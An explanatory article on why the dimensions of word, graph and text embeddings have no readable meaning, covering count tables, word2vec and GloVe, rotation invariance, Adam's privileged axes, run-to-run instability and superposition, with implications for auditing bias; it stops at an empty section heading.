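# Why the dimensions of word and graph embeddings have no readable meaning, and what that means for auditing them

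## From named columns to unnamed dimensions

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or a node of a graph (a person in a social network, for example). The list usually has a few hundred entries, and each position in it is a dimension. Embeddings let software treat similarity in meaning as closeness in space. A search engine can look for passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, and a program that classifies reviews as favourable or hostile can take embeddings as input. Nobody can look at dimension 57 of a typical embedding and say what it measures, although this was possible with older word vectors.

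### Counting neighbours

The older vectors rest on an idea of the linguist Zellig Harris, that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. To exploit it, one goes through a large body of text (a corpus) and counts, for each word, which other words stand within a few places of it. The outcome is a table with one row per word and one column per neighbouring word, or context. Here is a tiny one, with invented counts:

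| | drink | hot | play | string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 40 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| tea | 36 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| violin | 0 | 0 | 30 | 22 |

Each row is a vector, and every entry has a plain reading: "drink" stood near "coffee" forty times.

To compare two rows, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This is the inner product. For "coffee" and "tea" it comes to 2,142, for "coffee" and "violin" to 30. Common words have large counts and therefore large inner products with almost everything, so it is usual to divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

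$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Coffee" and "tea" score 0.99, while "coffee" and "violin" score 0.02.

Even this was an advance on common practice. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that many language systems treated words as atomic units, identified only by their position in a vocabulary list. As a vector, such a word has a 1 in its own column and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of any two different words is therefore zero, so "coffee" is no closer to "tea" than to "violin".

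The trouble with count tables is their width. Dev (2020), in the University of Utah doctoral dissertation *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, estimates that the vocabulary of most languages would fill about 100,000 columns or more. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, used English Wikipedia, which gave them 1.5 billion words of text. After dropping every word that occurred fewer than 100 times, they had 189,533 distinct words, each with its own row and column, for a total of about 36 billion cells. With only 300 columns, the same vocabulary needs about 57 million numbers.

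The saving in storage is smaller than those figures suggest, because most pairs of words never occur together and software can skip the empty cells. But a neural network that takes word vectors as input needs weights for every column, filled or not, so it needs far more input weights for 189,533 columns than for 300.

Compression may also help with generalisation. In a count table, "doctor" and "physician" are separate columns, so if one word appears near "doctor" and another near "physician", this does not make the two words' vectors any more similar. Three hundred columns are too few to keep all such near-duplicates apart, so words with roughly the same neighbours end up with roughly the same numbers. A classifier then applies what it has learned about one of these words to the others. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) names this closeness of similar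 words as the main advantage of learned vectors. Levy and Goldberg write only that dense vectors "arguably" generalise better.

### Local and distributed representations

The argument for spreading information over many units long predates word2vec. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe two ways to represent entities in a network of simple computing elements. A local representation gives each entity its own element. A distributed representation makes each entity a pattern over many elements, and each element belongs to the patterns of many entities.

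They argued for distributed representations because they help a network generalise, and gave an example about apes and onions. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by slightly changing the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. If gorillas have a similar pattern, they share most of those connections, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the corrections fall on the part of the pattern that all apes share, and liking onions becomes specific to chimpanzees. A network with one unit per ape does not generalise or correct itself this way automatically.

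Hinton and colleagues also saw an advantage in local codes. A dedicated unit is easy to name, and whoever built the network knows what it stands for. But they warned that this understanding can be illusory if the network's behavior really depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

In the apes example, somebody has to choose suitably similar patterns in advance. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) had the network learn them instead. The data were statements of the form "person, relationship, person", taken from two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The input had one unit per person, so all pairs of people started out equally similar. Hinton trained the network to predict the second person from the first person and the relationship, and in the process it learned its own pattern for each person.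 Word embeddings are learned in the same way, with a vocabulary in place of the family and neighbouring words in place of relatives.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what it is taken to represent. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons, and point out that each neuron must still represent something. In the count table, each column stands for one context word, so the code is local for context words but not for a concept such as gender, which affects the counts for "he", "her", "mother", "king" and hundreds of other words. A reader of the table knows what each number counts, but has to work out how the counts relate to such concepts.

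Distributing a code across many units therefore doesn't, on its own, make it unreadable. Hinton and colleagues described the active units of a pattern as "microfeatures", and Hinton discussed a unit that is active for every old person in the family trees. Each person activates many such units, and this unit is active for many people, but it still has a clear meaning and can be named.

### How word2vec and GloVe learn their vectors

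Word2vec is a software package that Google released in 2013. Its best-known method, skip-gram, doesn't use a count table. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the method's task as predicting the words around a given word.

Every word $w$ starts with two vectors of, say, 300 arbitrary numbers. One of them, $v_w$, serves when the word is the centre of attention, the other, $v'_w$, when it is a neighbour. The program moves through the corpus, and at each position it pairs the centre word $w_I$ with each word $w_O$ that stands within a few places. The score of a pair is the inner product $v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I}$. A softmax turns scores into probabilities:

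$$p(w_O\mid w_I)=\frac{\exp(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I})}{\sum_{w=1}^{W}\exp(v'_w\cdot v_{w_I})}$$

The program then slightly shifts all the vectors involved to make the observed neighbour more probable, and moves on to the next pair.

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary $W$, which Mikolov and colleagues put at between 100,000 and 10 million words, and computing it afresh for each pair is too slow. Their remedy, negative sampling, swaps the prediction for a yes-or-no question: did this pair come from the corpus, or did someone make it up? For each real pair the program draws $k$ random words as false neighbours and adjusts the vectors to increase

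$$\log\sigma(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{w_i\sim P_n}\left[\log\sigma(-v'_{w_i}\cdot v_{w_I})\right]$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $P_n$ is the distribution from which the false neighbours come. Real pairs end up with large inner products and random pairs with small or negative ones. Between 5 and 20 false neighbours work well for small corpora, and 2 to 5 are enough for large ones.

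One version of this took 36 minutes to train on a billion words of news text, with a vocabulary of 692,000 and 300 dimensions. Mikolov and colleagues tested the vectors on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" They answered this by computing Berlin − Germany + France and finding the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. The 36-minute model got 61% of such questions right, though nobody had given it any information about capital cities. Differences between vectors evidently carry meaning, whether or not the individual numbers do.

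GloVe, short for Global Vectors, appeared in 2014 and starts from the counts themselves. If $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, training minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ are again a word vector and a context vector, the $b$ terms are adjustments for each word, and $f$ limits the influence of rare pairs. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) interpret the formula to mean that words that often occur near each other should have a large inner product, and words that do not should have a small one.

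*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) presents skip-gram and GloVe as variants of one scheme, which fits the inner product of a word vector and a context vector to a corpus statistic. The variants differ in which statistic they use, how they penalize a mismatch, and how much weight they give each word-context pair.

### The count table inside word2vec

For skip-gram with negative sampling, Levy and Goldberg worked out what that statistic is. Take a single word $w$ and a single context $c$, and call their inner product $x$. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the separate totals, and $|D|$ for the number of all pairs. Everything in the training objective that depends on $x$ is then

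$$\#(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x)$$

The left-hand term grows with $x$, in proportion to how often the pair really occurs. The right-hand term shrinks with $x$, in proportion to how often the pair comes up among the random draws. Set the derivative to zero and the two balance at

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first expression on the right is the pair's pointwise mutual information, or PMI, a measure linguists had already used for decades. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If a pair would occur 10 times by chance but occurs 200 times, its PMI is log 20, about 3.0. With $k=5$, its inner product should be about 1.4.

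So word2vec does have a count table behind it, with PMI values in place of raw counts. The table is a very large matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. Training fits two narrow matrices, $W$ for the word vectors and $C$ for the context vectors, so that their product $WC^\top$ reproduces the table. Each row of $W$ still corresponds to a named word, but its 300 columns are only the dimensions that the multiplication sums over, and they have no names.

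The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to take its ideal value independently of the others, and vectors used in practice do not. With $k=1$, Levy and Goldberg found the objective 31.4% away from its best possible value at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. Within this limit, skip-gram fits frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones, because frequent pairs weigh most in the objective.

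They also asked what one loses by keeping the named columns. They subtracted $\log k$ from each entry in the PMI table and replaced negative values with zero, which leaves a sparse vector of 189,533 columns for each word. They compared these vectors with 1,000-dimensional vectors from skip-gram and from singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a matrix. These are the best results for each method over three values of $k$. The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, and the analogy scores are the share of correct answers.

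| Test | Named columns | SVD | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (WordSim353) | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| Word similarity (MEN) | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| Mixed analogies | 0.655 | 0.567 | 0.619 |
| Grammatical analogies | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.627 |

The readable vectors match or slightly outperform skip-gram on three of the four tests. Skip-gram does clearly better on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", but compression is very unlikely to be the reason, since SVD also compresses and does no better on these analogies than the readable vectors. Levy and Goldberg suspect the reason is the extra weight that skip-gram gives to frequent pairs. These results suggest that compression mainly makes the vectors more compact and does little for accuracy.

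Training fits inner products between word vectors and context vectors, but users then discard the context vectors and compare words with words. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that similar words must come out close together. Freyaldenhoven gives a partial proof, assuming that documents are mixtures of topics. If the vectors match their PMI target exactly, two words whose frequencies across topics are proportional receive identical vectors.

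### From words to graphs and passages

A graph also has a table with named columns. It has one row and one column per node, and a 1 wherever an edge joins the two. DeepWalk, from 2014, compresses this information with skip-gram. It takes many random walks from every node, moving to a random neighbour at each step and listing the nodes it visits. It then trains skip-gram on the lists, treating each list as a sentence and each node as a word. Nodes that often lie a few steps apart on the same walk end up with large inner products. To avoid the slow sum in the softmax, DeepWalk arranges the nodes in a binary tree and predicts the path to a node, a technique that word2vec also offers.

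node2vec (2016) uses negative sampling instead, and changes how the walk goes. Suppose the walk has just stepped from node $t$ to node $v$. The next step leads back to $t$ with weight $1/p$, to a neighbour of $v$ that also has an edge to $t$ with weight 1, and to any other neighbour of $v$ with weight $1/q$. A large $q$ keeps the walk close to where it began, while a small one sends it outward. The choice of $p$ and $q$ therefore settles which nodes count as each other's context, and the rest is skip-gram as before. Dev places embeddings of knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things, in the same family.

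Word2vec produces a dictionary with one fixed vector per word, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have the same vector. Current text embedding models instead run a whole passage through a language model, which computes a vector for each word or word fragment that depends on the rest of the passage. They then combine these into a single vector for the passage, often by averaging them, as Freyaldenhoven notes of sentence encoders. The models are commonly trained further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so that the vectors of paired texts have a higher cosine similarity than those of unrelated texts. These vectors have no underlying count table with named columns, as skip-gram's do in PMI, but users still compare them by inner product or cosine, and their dimensions still have no names.

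### The trade-off as Dev states it

Dev describes a drawback of efficient distributed representations as "the loss of feature to dimension mapping". A feature-to-dimension mapping lists which named feature each dimension records. In a count table, the column headings are that mapping. In an embedding, Dev argues, concepts occupy combinations of dimensions instead, which causes "obfuscation" in how the embedding captures them. The practical worry is bias. If an embedding has picked up an association between race and notions of good and bad from its corpus, no column heading shows it, and the association passes unnoticed into any software that uses the vectors.

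Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) report in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that researchers commonly consider the dimensions uninterpretable, unlike those of earlier sparse models. Dev goes further by attributing the loss of the names to the compression.

The dimensions could have lost their names for two separate reasons. First, training fits inner products, and rotating the whole space leaves every inner product unchanged, so the 300 axes of a finished embedding may be just one of infinitely many sets that would have worked equally well. Second, people can name far more than 300 properties of words, and if an embedding holds most of them, they cannot each have their own dimension. Dev refers to this second reason when writing that the concepts are no longer orthogonal (at right angles to one another) because so many have to fit into so few dimensions.

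An embedding could have arbitrary axes without having more concepts than dimensions, or the reverse. It might hold exactly 300 concepts in 300 dimensions, all at right angles, and still be unreadable because its axes don't line up with the concepts. Or training might fix the axes completely while the embedding represents ten thousand concepts in those 300 dimensions. The difference matters to anyone trying to recover named columns. The right rotation would be enough to fix arbitrary axes, but no rotation can give each of ten thousand concepts its own column when there are only 300.

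## Why training does not fix the axes

One line of algebra proves that the axes of an embedding are arbitrary as far as the training objective is concerned. Let $V$ hold the word vectors, one column per word, and let $U$ hold the context vectors, one row per context. Word2vec and GloVe fit the product $UV$ to a corpus statistic, and neither matrix enters the objective in any other way. Now take any invertible $d\times d$ matrix $A$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and replace $V$ with $AV$ and $U$ with $UA^{-1}$:

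$$(UA^{-1})(AV)=UV$$

Every inner product between a context vector and a word vector stays the same, so the embedding fits the corpus exactly as well as before, even though every number in it may have changed.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, make this argument for word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a count table with SVD. The argument holds despite GloVe's extra terms for each word, because $A$ does not change them. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, reach the same result for skip-gram with negative sampling, treated as a statistical model. With $K$ dimensions, there are $K^2$ independent ways to change the parameters without changing the probability that the model gives to the corpus. Statisticians call such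 a model non-identifiable. Training on more text does not fix this, because the same changes are possible for every corpus.

### What cosine similarity can and cannot tolerate

For users, who compare words with words, the choice of $A$ can matter. After the change, the inner product of two word vectors is

$$(Av)\cdot(Aw)=v^\top(A^\top A)\,w$$

This equals $v\cdot w$ for all pairs only if $A^\top A$ is the identity matrix, meaning that $A$ is orthogonal (a rotation or a reflection). Uniform scaling of the whole space also preserves cosine similarity, but any other $A$ can change it. For example, the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every word vector and dividing the first coordinate of every context vector by three leaves the fit to the corpus unchanged, but the two word vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

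For $d=300$, the matrix $A$ has 300² = 90,000 free parameters. Rotations account for 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 of them and uniform scaling for one. That leaves 45,149 independent ways to change an embedding's cosines without changing the training objective.

Carrington and colleagues measured how much this matters on standard tests. They took pretrained 300-dimensional vectors, multiplied each dimension by its own factor, and tuned the 300 factors to agree with human ratings of word similarity. On WordSim-353, the correlation with the ratings rose from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec. On SimLex-999, it rose from 0.371 to 0.560 for GloVe and from 0.441 to 0.583 for word2vec. These gains are overstated, because they tuned the factors on the test pairs themselves, and 300 factors are a lot for 353 pairs. They say that anyone using the method would need cross-validation.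 Still, the gains are larger than many of the differences people cite as evidence that one embedding method is better than another.

Another experiment multiplied GloVe's dimensions by random factors in each of a thousand trials. The scores varied widely, and the original vectors scored near the top of the range. So although all these solutions satisfy the objective equally well, training does not seem to arrive at one of them at random.

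### Narrowing the freedom to rotations

A common way to remove the stretches is to penalise long vectors, by adding a multiple of $\|U\|^2+\|V\|^2$ (the sum of all squared entries) to the objective. A rotation leaves every length as it was, so the penalty cannot distinguish between rotated copies. Stretching is different. Write $P=A^\top A$. The penalty on the transformed pair is then

$$\operatorname{tr}(P^{-1}U^\top U)+\operatorname{tr}(P\,VV^\top)$$

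where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. As long as the embedding really uses all its dimensions, this is a strictly convex function of $P$ and has a single minimum. That fixes $P$, and any two matrices $A$ with the same $A^\top A$ differ only by an orthogonal transformation. The 90,000 free parameters have shrunk to 44,850. An earlier paper by Mu and colleagues had offered such a penalty as a way to make the embedding identifiable. Yrjänäinen and colleagues object that it does so only up to a rotation, and that every orientation remains equally good.

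Carrington and colleagues achieve the same result by requiring $VV^\top$ to be the identity matrix. Imposing this on the ready-made vectors raised three of the four similarity scores but lowered word2vec's score on WordSim-353 from 0.700 to 0.645.

Removing the rotations as well requires a convention. One option, also from Carrington and colleagues, is to further require that the columns of $U$ be orthogonal, be ordered from longest to shortest, and each begin with a positive entry. Yrjänäinen and colleagues instead freeze the context vectors of any $K$ words at linearly independent vectors chosen in advance. They prove that this makes skip-gram identifiable without limiting what it can represent. In practice they take the frozen values from an earlier fit, and the choice of words had no effect on their results.

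With either convention, each coordinate has a definite value that another researcher could reproduce. But the axes come from the convention, and nothing in it makes an axis line up with gender or sentiment. (Choosing a rotation because it makes the axes readable is a separate undertaking.)

### Turning royalty and gender by 45 degrees

A toy embedding with two readable dimensions shows what a rotation does. The first dimension records royalty. The second records gender, with positive numbers for male. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives each word two new coordinates:

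$$x=\frac{\text{royalty}-\text{gender}}{\sqrt2},\qquad y=\frac{\text{royalty}+\text{gender}}{\sqrt2}$$

| Word | Royalty | Gender | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| queen | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| woman | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The inner products do not change. For king and queen, the inner product was 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 and is now 0 × 1.41 + 1.41 × 0 = 0. It is still 1 for king and man and for queen and woman, and still −1 for king and woman, queen and man, and man and woman. The lengths are also unchanged, at √2 for king and queen and 1 for man and woman. Analogies still work, since king − man + woman gives (1.41, 0), which is queen.

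Gender no longer has its own column. King and man, the two male words, differ in both $x$ and $y$. Gender is now given by the difference between the coordinates, $(y-x)/\sqrt2$, which is 1 for king and man and −1 for queen and woman. A classifier that takes weighted sums of the coordinates will find this combination as easily as it would have found the original column, but a person reading down the columns probably won't notice it.

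Suppose somebody tries to remove gender from the embedding by deleting a coordinate. In the original version, deleting the second column works. King and queen are both left with 1 and man and woman with 0, so the sexes can't be told apart. In the rotated version, deleting $x$ leaves king at 1.41, man at 0.71, queen at 0 and woman at −0.71. The male words are all above 0.35 and the female words all below it, so one cut-off still recovers gender perfectly. The deletion damages royalty instead, because the royals are at 1.41 and 0 and the commoners at 0.71 and −0.71, and no single cut-off separates the two groups. Deleting $y$ rather than $x$ fails in the same way.

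### What the corpus does determine

An objective with no penalty determines only the inner products between word and context vectors, and therefore the predicted probability that a given word and context occur together. Yrjänäinen and colleagues use these probabilities to compare embeddings whose coordinates are not comparable. If a penalty or constraint leaves only rotations undetermined, the objective also determines the lengths of the word vectors and the distances and angles between them.

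Freyaldenhoven works out what those distances mean if documents are mixtures of $K$ topics. For two words $v$ and $u$, let $R_{vu}$ be the ratio whose logarithm is their PMI. Suppose an embedding reproduces $R_{vu}-1$ as the inner product of $v$ and $u$, with the same matrix serving for words and contexts. Any two such embeddings with $K-1$ dimensions differ by an orthogonal transformation, and in all of them

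$$\|\beta_v-\beta_u\|^2=(\tilde B_v-\tilde B_u)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\tilde B_v-\tilde B_u)$$

Here $\beta_v$ is the embedding of $v$. The vector $\tilde B_v$ lists how frequent $v$ is in each topic relative to its overall frequency, and $\Sigma$ describes how the topics vary together across documents. The distance between two words is therefore a weighted measure of how differently they are spread over the topics. Freyaldenhoven calls this the topic-loading geometry. Different sets of topics can generate the same text, but the distances are the same whichever set one assumes. Adding dimensions beyond $K-1$ does not change them either.

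Word2vec and GloVe fit a logarithm of $R_{vu}$, so they do not meet the condition exactly. Freyaldenhoven proves that skip-gram with negative sampling recovers the same geometry with some distortion.

The ambiguity in the axes does no harm to software that uses embeddings. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) considers models that embed categories and make a prediction from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Rotating the embedding and rotating the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Papageorgiou concludes that interpretation should focus on predictive performance and structural relationships rather than on coordinate values.

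### Two runs on the same corpus

If the corpus does not fix the axes, two training runs that start from different random numbers should end up with unrelated axes but much the same geometry. Tian, Kulkarni and colleagues (2016), in *On the Convergent Properties of Word Embedding Methods*, trained GloVe and skip-gram twice each on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news, with 300 dimensions and a vocabulary of 400,000. Each method's two runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. They then paired each dimension of one run with a dimension of the other to give the highest total correlation. They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of dimensions that correlate best across the two runs.

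| | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy accuracy, first run | 74.02% | 65.83% |
| Analogy accuracy, second run | 74.01% | 65.72% |
| Average correlation, paired dimensions | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| Average correlation, best combinations | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The paired dimensions are only weakly related. If both runs had produced the same 300 axes in a different order, the average would be close to 1. Even if half of the axes also had their signs reversed, it would be about 0.5. The combinations match far better, and for GloVe about 200 of them match almost perfectly.

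Rotation cannot explain why the correlation is 0.74 rather than 1, because canonical correlation analysis already allows for any linear change of axes. The two GloVe runs had almost identical accuracy but produced different answers to some questions. For "brothers is to sisters as grandson is to", one run returned "niece" and the other "granddaughter".

Estimates of how much the geometry itself varies from run to run depend heavily on the measure. *RPD* (2020) proposes a distance between embeddings based on the inner products between words, which rotation does not change. The average distance between runs with different starting values is 0.027 for skip-gram and 0.059 for GloVe. Changing the corpus produces much larger distances, from 0.119 to 0.175 for skip-gram and from 0.686 to 0.758 for GloVe.

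*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) uses a stricter test, the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. In his Heidelberg master's thesis, *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained more than 10,000 models in seven languages and describes the instability between runs as surprisingly strong. The disagreement with *RPD* is probably smaller than it sounds, because many words have dozens of neighbours at nearly the same distance, and a tiny change in the cosines is enough to reshuffle the top ten.

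Some researchers argue that this noise has already misled others. Rettenmeier recounts a dispute about historical texts, in which one group derived statistical laws of how words change their meaning and another replied that the laws were artefacts of unstable embeddings. Rettenmeier proposes rotating the embeddings from several runs into alignment and averaging them. An auditor who reports a word's nearest neighbours from a single run faces the same problem, so using several runs would be safer.

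### Optimisers that depend on the axes

Besides an objective, training needs an optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient (the direction in which the objective changes fastest) into a change in the parameters. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, takes steps proportional to the gradient. If we rotate the starting values, the gradient rotates with them, and so does every later step, so the whole training run is a rotated copy of the original. Provided the starting values are equally likely in every orientation, the finished embedding is too, and an axis can be special only by chance.

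Stretching does affect gradient descent. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) considers pairs of matrices that affect a language model's output only through their product. Multiplying one by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. But the gradient for the enlarged matrix is $c$ times smaller, so a step moves it $c^2$ times less relative to its size. After the next step, the two versions no longer compute the same function. Gradient descent therefore preserves only some of the symmetries of the objective.

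*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) cites earlier proofs that gradient descent with very small steps never changes the difference between $U^\top U$ and $VV^\top$. If $U$ and $V$ both start near zero, the difference stays near zero, the same balance that a penalty on length would produce. Training should therefore roughly settle the stretches even without a penalty, while leaving the orientation to chance. Real training takes larger and noisier steps, so the balance is only approximate. This balance may explain why GloVe's original vectors scored so well against randomly stretched ones.

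Many models use a different kind of optimiser, such as AdaGrad or Adam, which tracks the size of each coordinate's past gradients and divides that coordinate's next step by that size. Rettenmeier notes that GloVe uses AdaGrad. Developers commonly train transformers, the neural networks behind current language models and text embeddings, with Adam or a close variant.

Because Adam rescales each coordinate separately, its steps depend on the choice of axes. On the first step, it moves every coordinate by about the same amount, whatever the size of that coordinate's gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Ignoring the learning rate and the sign, the step is (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam's step in those axes is also (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The same gradient has therefore produced steps in two directions, 45 degrees apart.

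Singh proves that Adam treats two sets of axes alike only if reordering coordinates and flipping signs can turn one set into the other. In one test, nine optimisers had to reconstruct a hidden 40-by-40 matrix from measurements that many other matrices fit equally well. The four optimisers whose behaviour doesn't change when the axes are rotated had errors of at most 0.313, while the five that work coordinate by coordinate, including Adam, had errors of at least 0.337. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate step sizes with one shared size, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function but had rotated attention matrices. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrix products that should have agreed were 56% apart.

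Rotating the training data can produce the same effect. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane. On the original points, Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. When they rotated the points by less than six degrees, it learned a straight line that was worse than the one gradient descent finds.

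The starting values can also tie a result to the axes. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on models that compare images with text, lists them with Adam as the main ways training can depend on the axes. Drawing each starting value uniformly from a fixed interval favours some directions over others, because the possible values fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than along its axes. The usual penalty on large weights does not depend on the axes.

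### Privileged axes in transformers

The objective gives no reason to expect special axes, but Adam does, so whether they appear is an empirical question. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, examines this question in response to earlier findings about transformers. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, always through a matrix. As in the argument about $UV$, one could transform the stream, adjust all the matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs. This suggests that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions.

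Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which suggests that the axes are not arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues saw the same in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all 1,280 coordinates and add only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to each.

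Kurtosis, a statistic for how often extreme values occur, can test for special axes without a chosen threshold. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The stream's coordinates had a far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors. The extreme values therefore depended on the choice of axes.

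Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. A normalisation step in the architecture depends slightly on the axes, but replacing it with one that does not made no difference. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, because rotating the finished model barely changed its predictions, and models trained with random rotations built into the stream learned just as well, with a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream itself. Adam was the strongest remaining candidate, though they did not consider the case proved. In a small language model, replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum removes the outliers.

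So in models trained with Adam, the axes are not completely arbitrary, because some coordinates are unusual. But those coordinates don't necessarily mean anything. A coordinate that held the value 50 for every word would stand out in any such test and carry no information about the words. The model also works without its special axes, as the built-in rotations showed. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to rotate finished language models so that the outliers disappear and the outputs stay the same, which makes it easier to store the numbers with only four bits each.

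A meaningful axis should also reappear when the same model is trained again from a new start. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream, and several copies of a much smaller transformer. For each pair of copies, McCann computed the rotation that best maps the activations of one onto those of the other. These rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If the copies had shared the same axes in a different order, the rotations would have been close to a reordering of the coordinates. They were only about 7% closer to a reordering than to no change at all, as one would expect by chance. The smaller transformer, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, showed the same pattern. An optimiser that favours the axes evidently does not put the same content on the same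 axis each time, although a test over all 512 dimensions could easily miss a few that do match.

McCann goes further and argues that the copies compute the same thing up to a rotation. Part of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a dense vector from a longer code with few active entries. When an autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia was applied to another, it did worse in most layers than guessing the average. After the rotation, it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance.

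In the smaller transformer, the autoencoder also recovered 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance, so recovering most of the variance is weak evidence that individual features match. A more direct test on Pythia checked whether the entries of the code became active on the same text in both copies. Accounting for the rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. The rotation therefore explains a good part of the difference between the copies, but much remains unexplained, and McCann did not test large models.

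The axes move even during a single training run. In one Pythia model, the best-fitting rotation between the embeddings at step 3,000 and step 143,000 was about half as large as the rotations between separately trained copies. An auditor who has worked out what dimension 57 represents in one version of a model would have to work it out again for the next version.

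## More concepts than dimensions

If an embedding holds more concepts than it has dimensions, no rotation can give every concept its own axis. Researchers use the term "superposition" for storing the extra concepts along overlapping directions.

The smallest example needs only a plane. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give red, green and blue one direction each, 120 degrees apart:

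$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A colour is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of red, green or blue in the colour. A rotation can place red on an axis, as here, but green and blue then each need both axes.

The inner product of a point with the red direction gives a reading of how much red is at that point. Any two of the three directions have an inner product of −0.5, so pure green gives a reading of 1 for green and −0.5 for both red and blue. The false readings of −0.5 are called interference. In this case, replacing every negative reading with zero, an operation called ReLU in neural networks, removes the interference and leaves only green.

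The threshold is less accurate for mixtures. Full red and full green together give readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the threshold picks out the right two colours but halves their strength. Full red with 0.4 of green gives 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the threshold removes the green. The weaker of two colours remains only if it is more than half as strong as the other.

The green is still recoverable, because no two mixtures of at most two colours share a point. A more careful calculation than a threshold returns exactly 1 and 0.4. With three colours, no calculation can reliably recover the mixture, because different mixtures can share a point. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so white lands on the same point as black, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a dark red coincides with a salmon pink.

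### Nearly perpendicular directions

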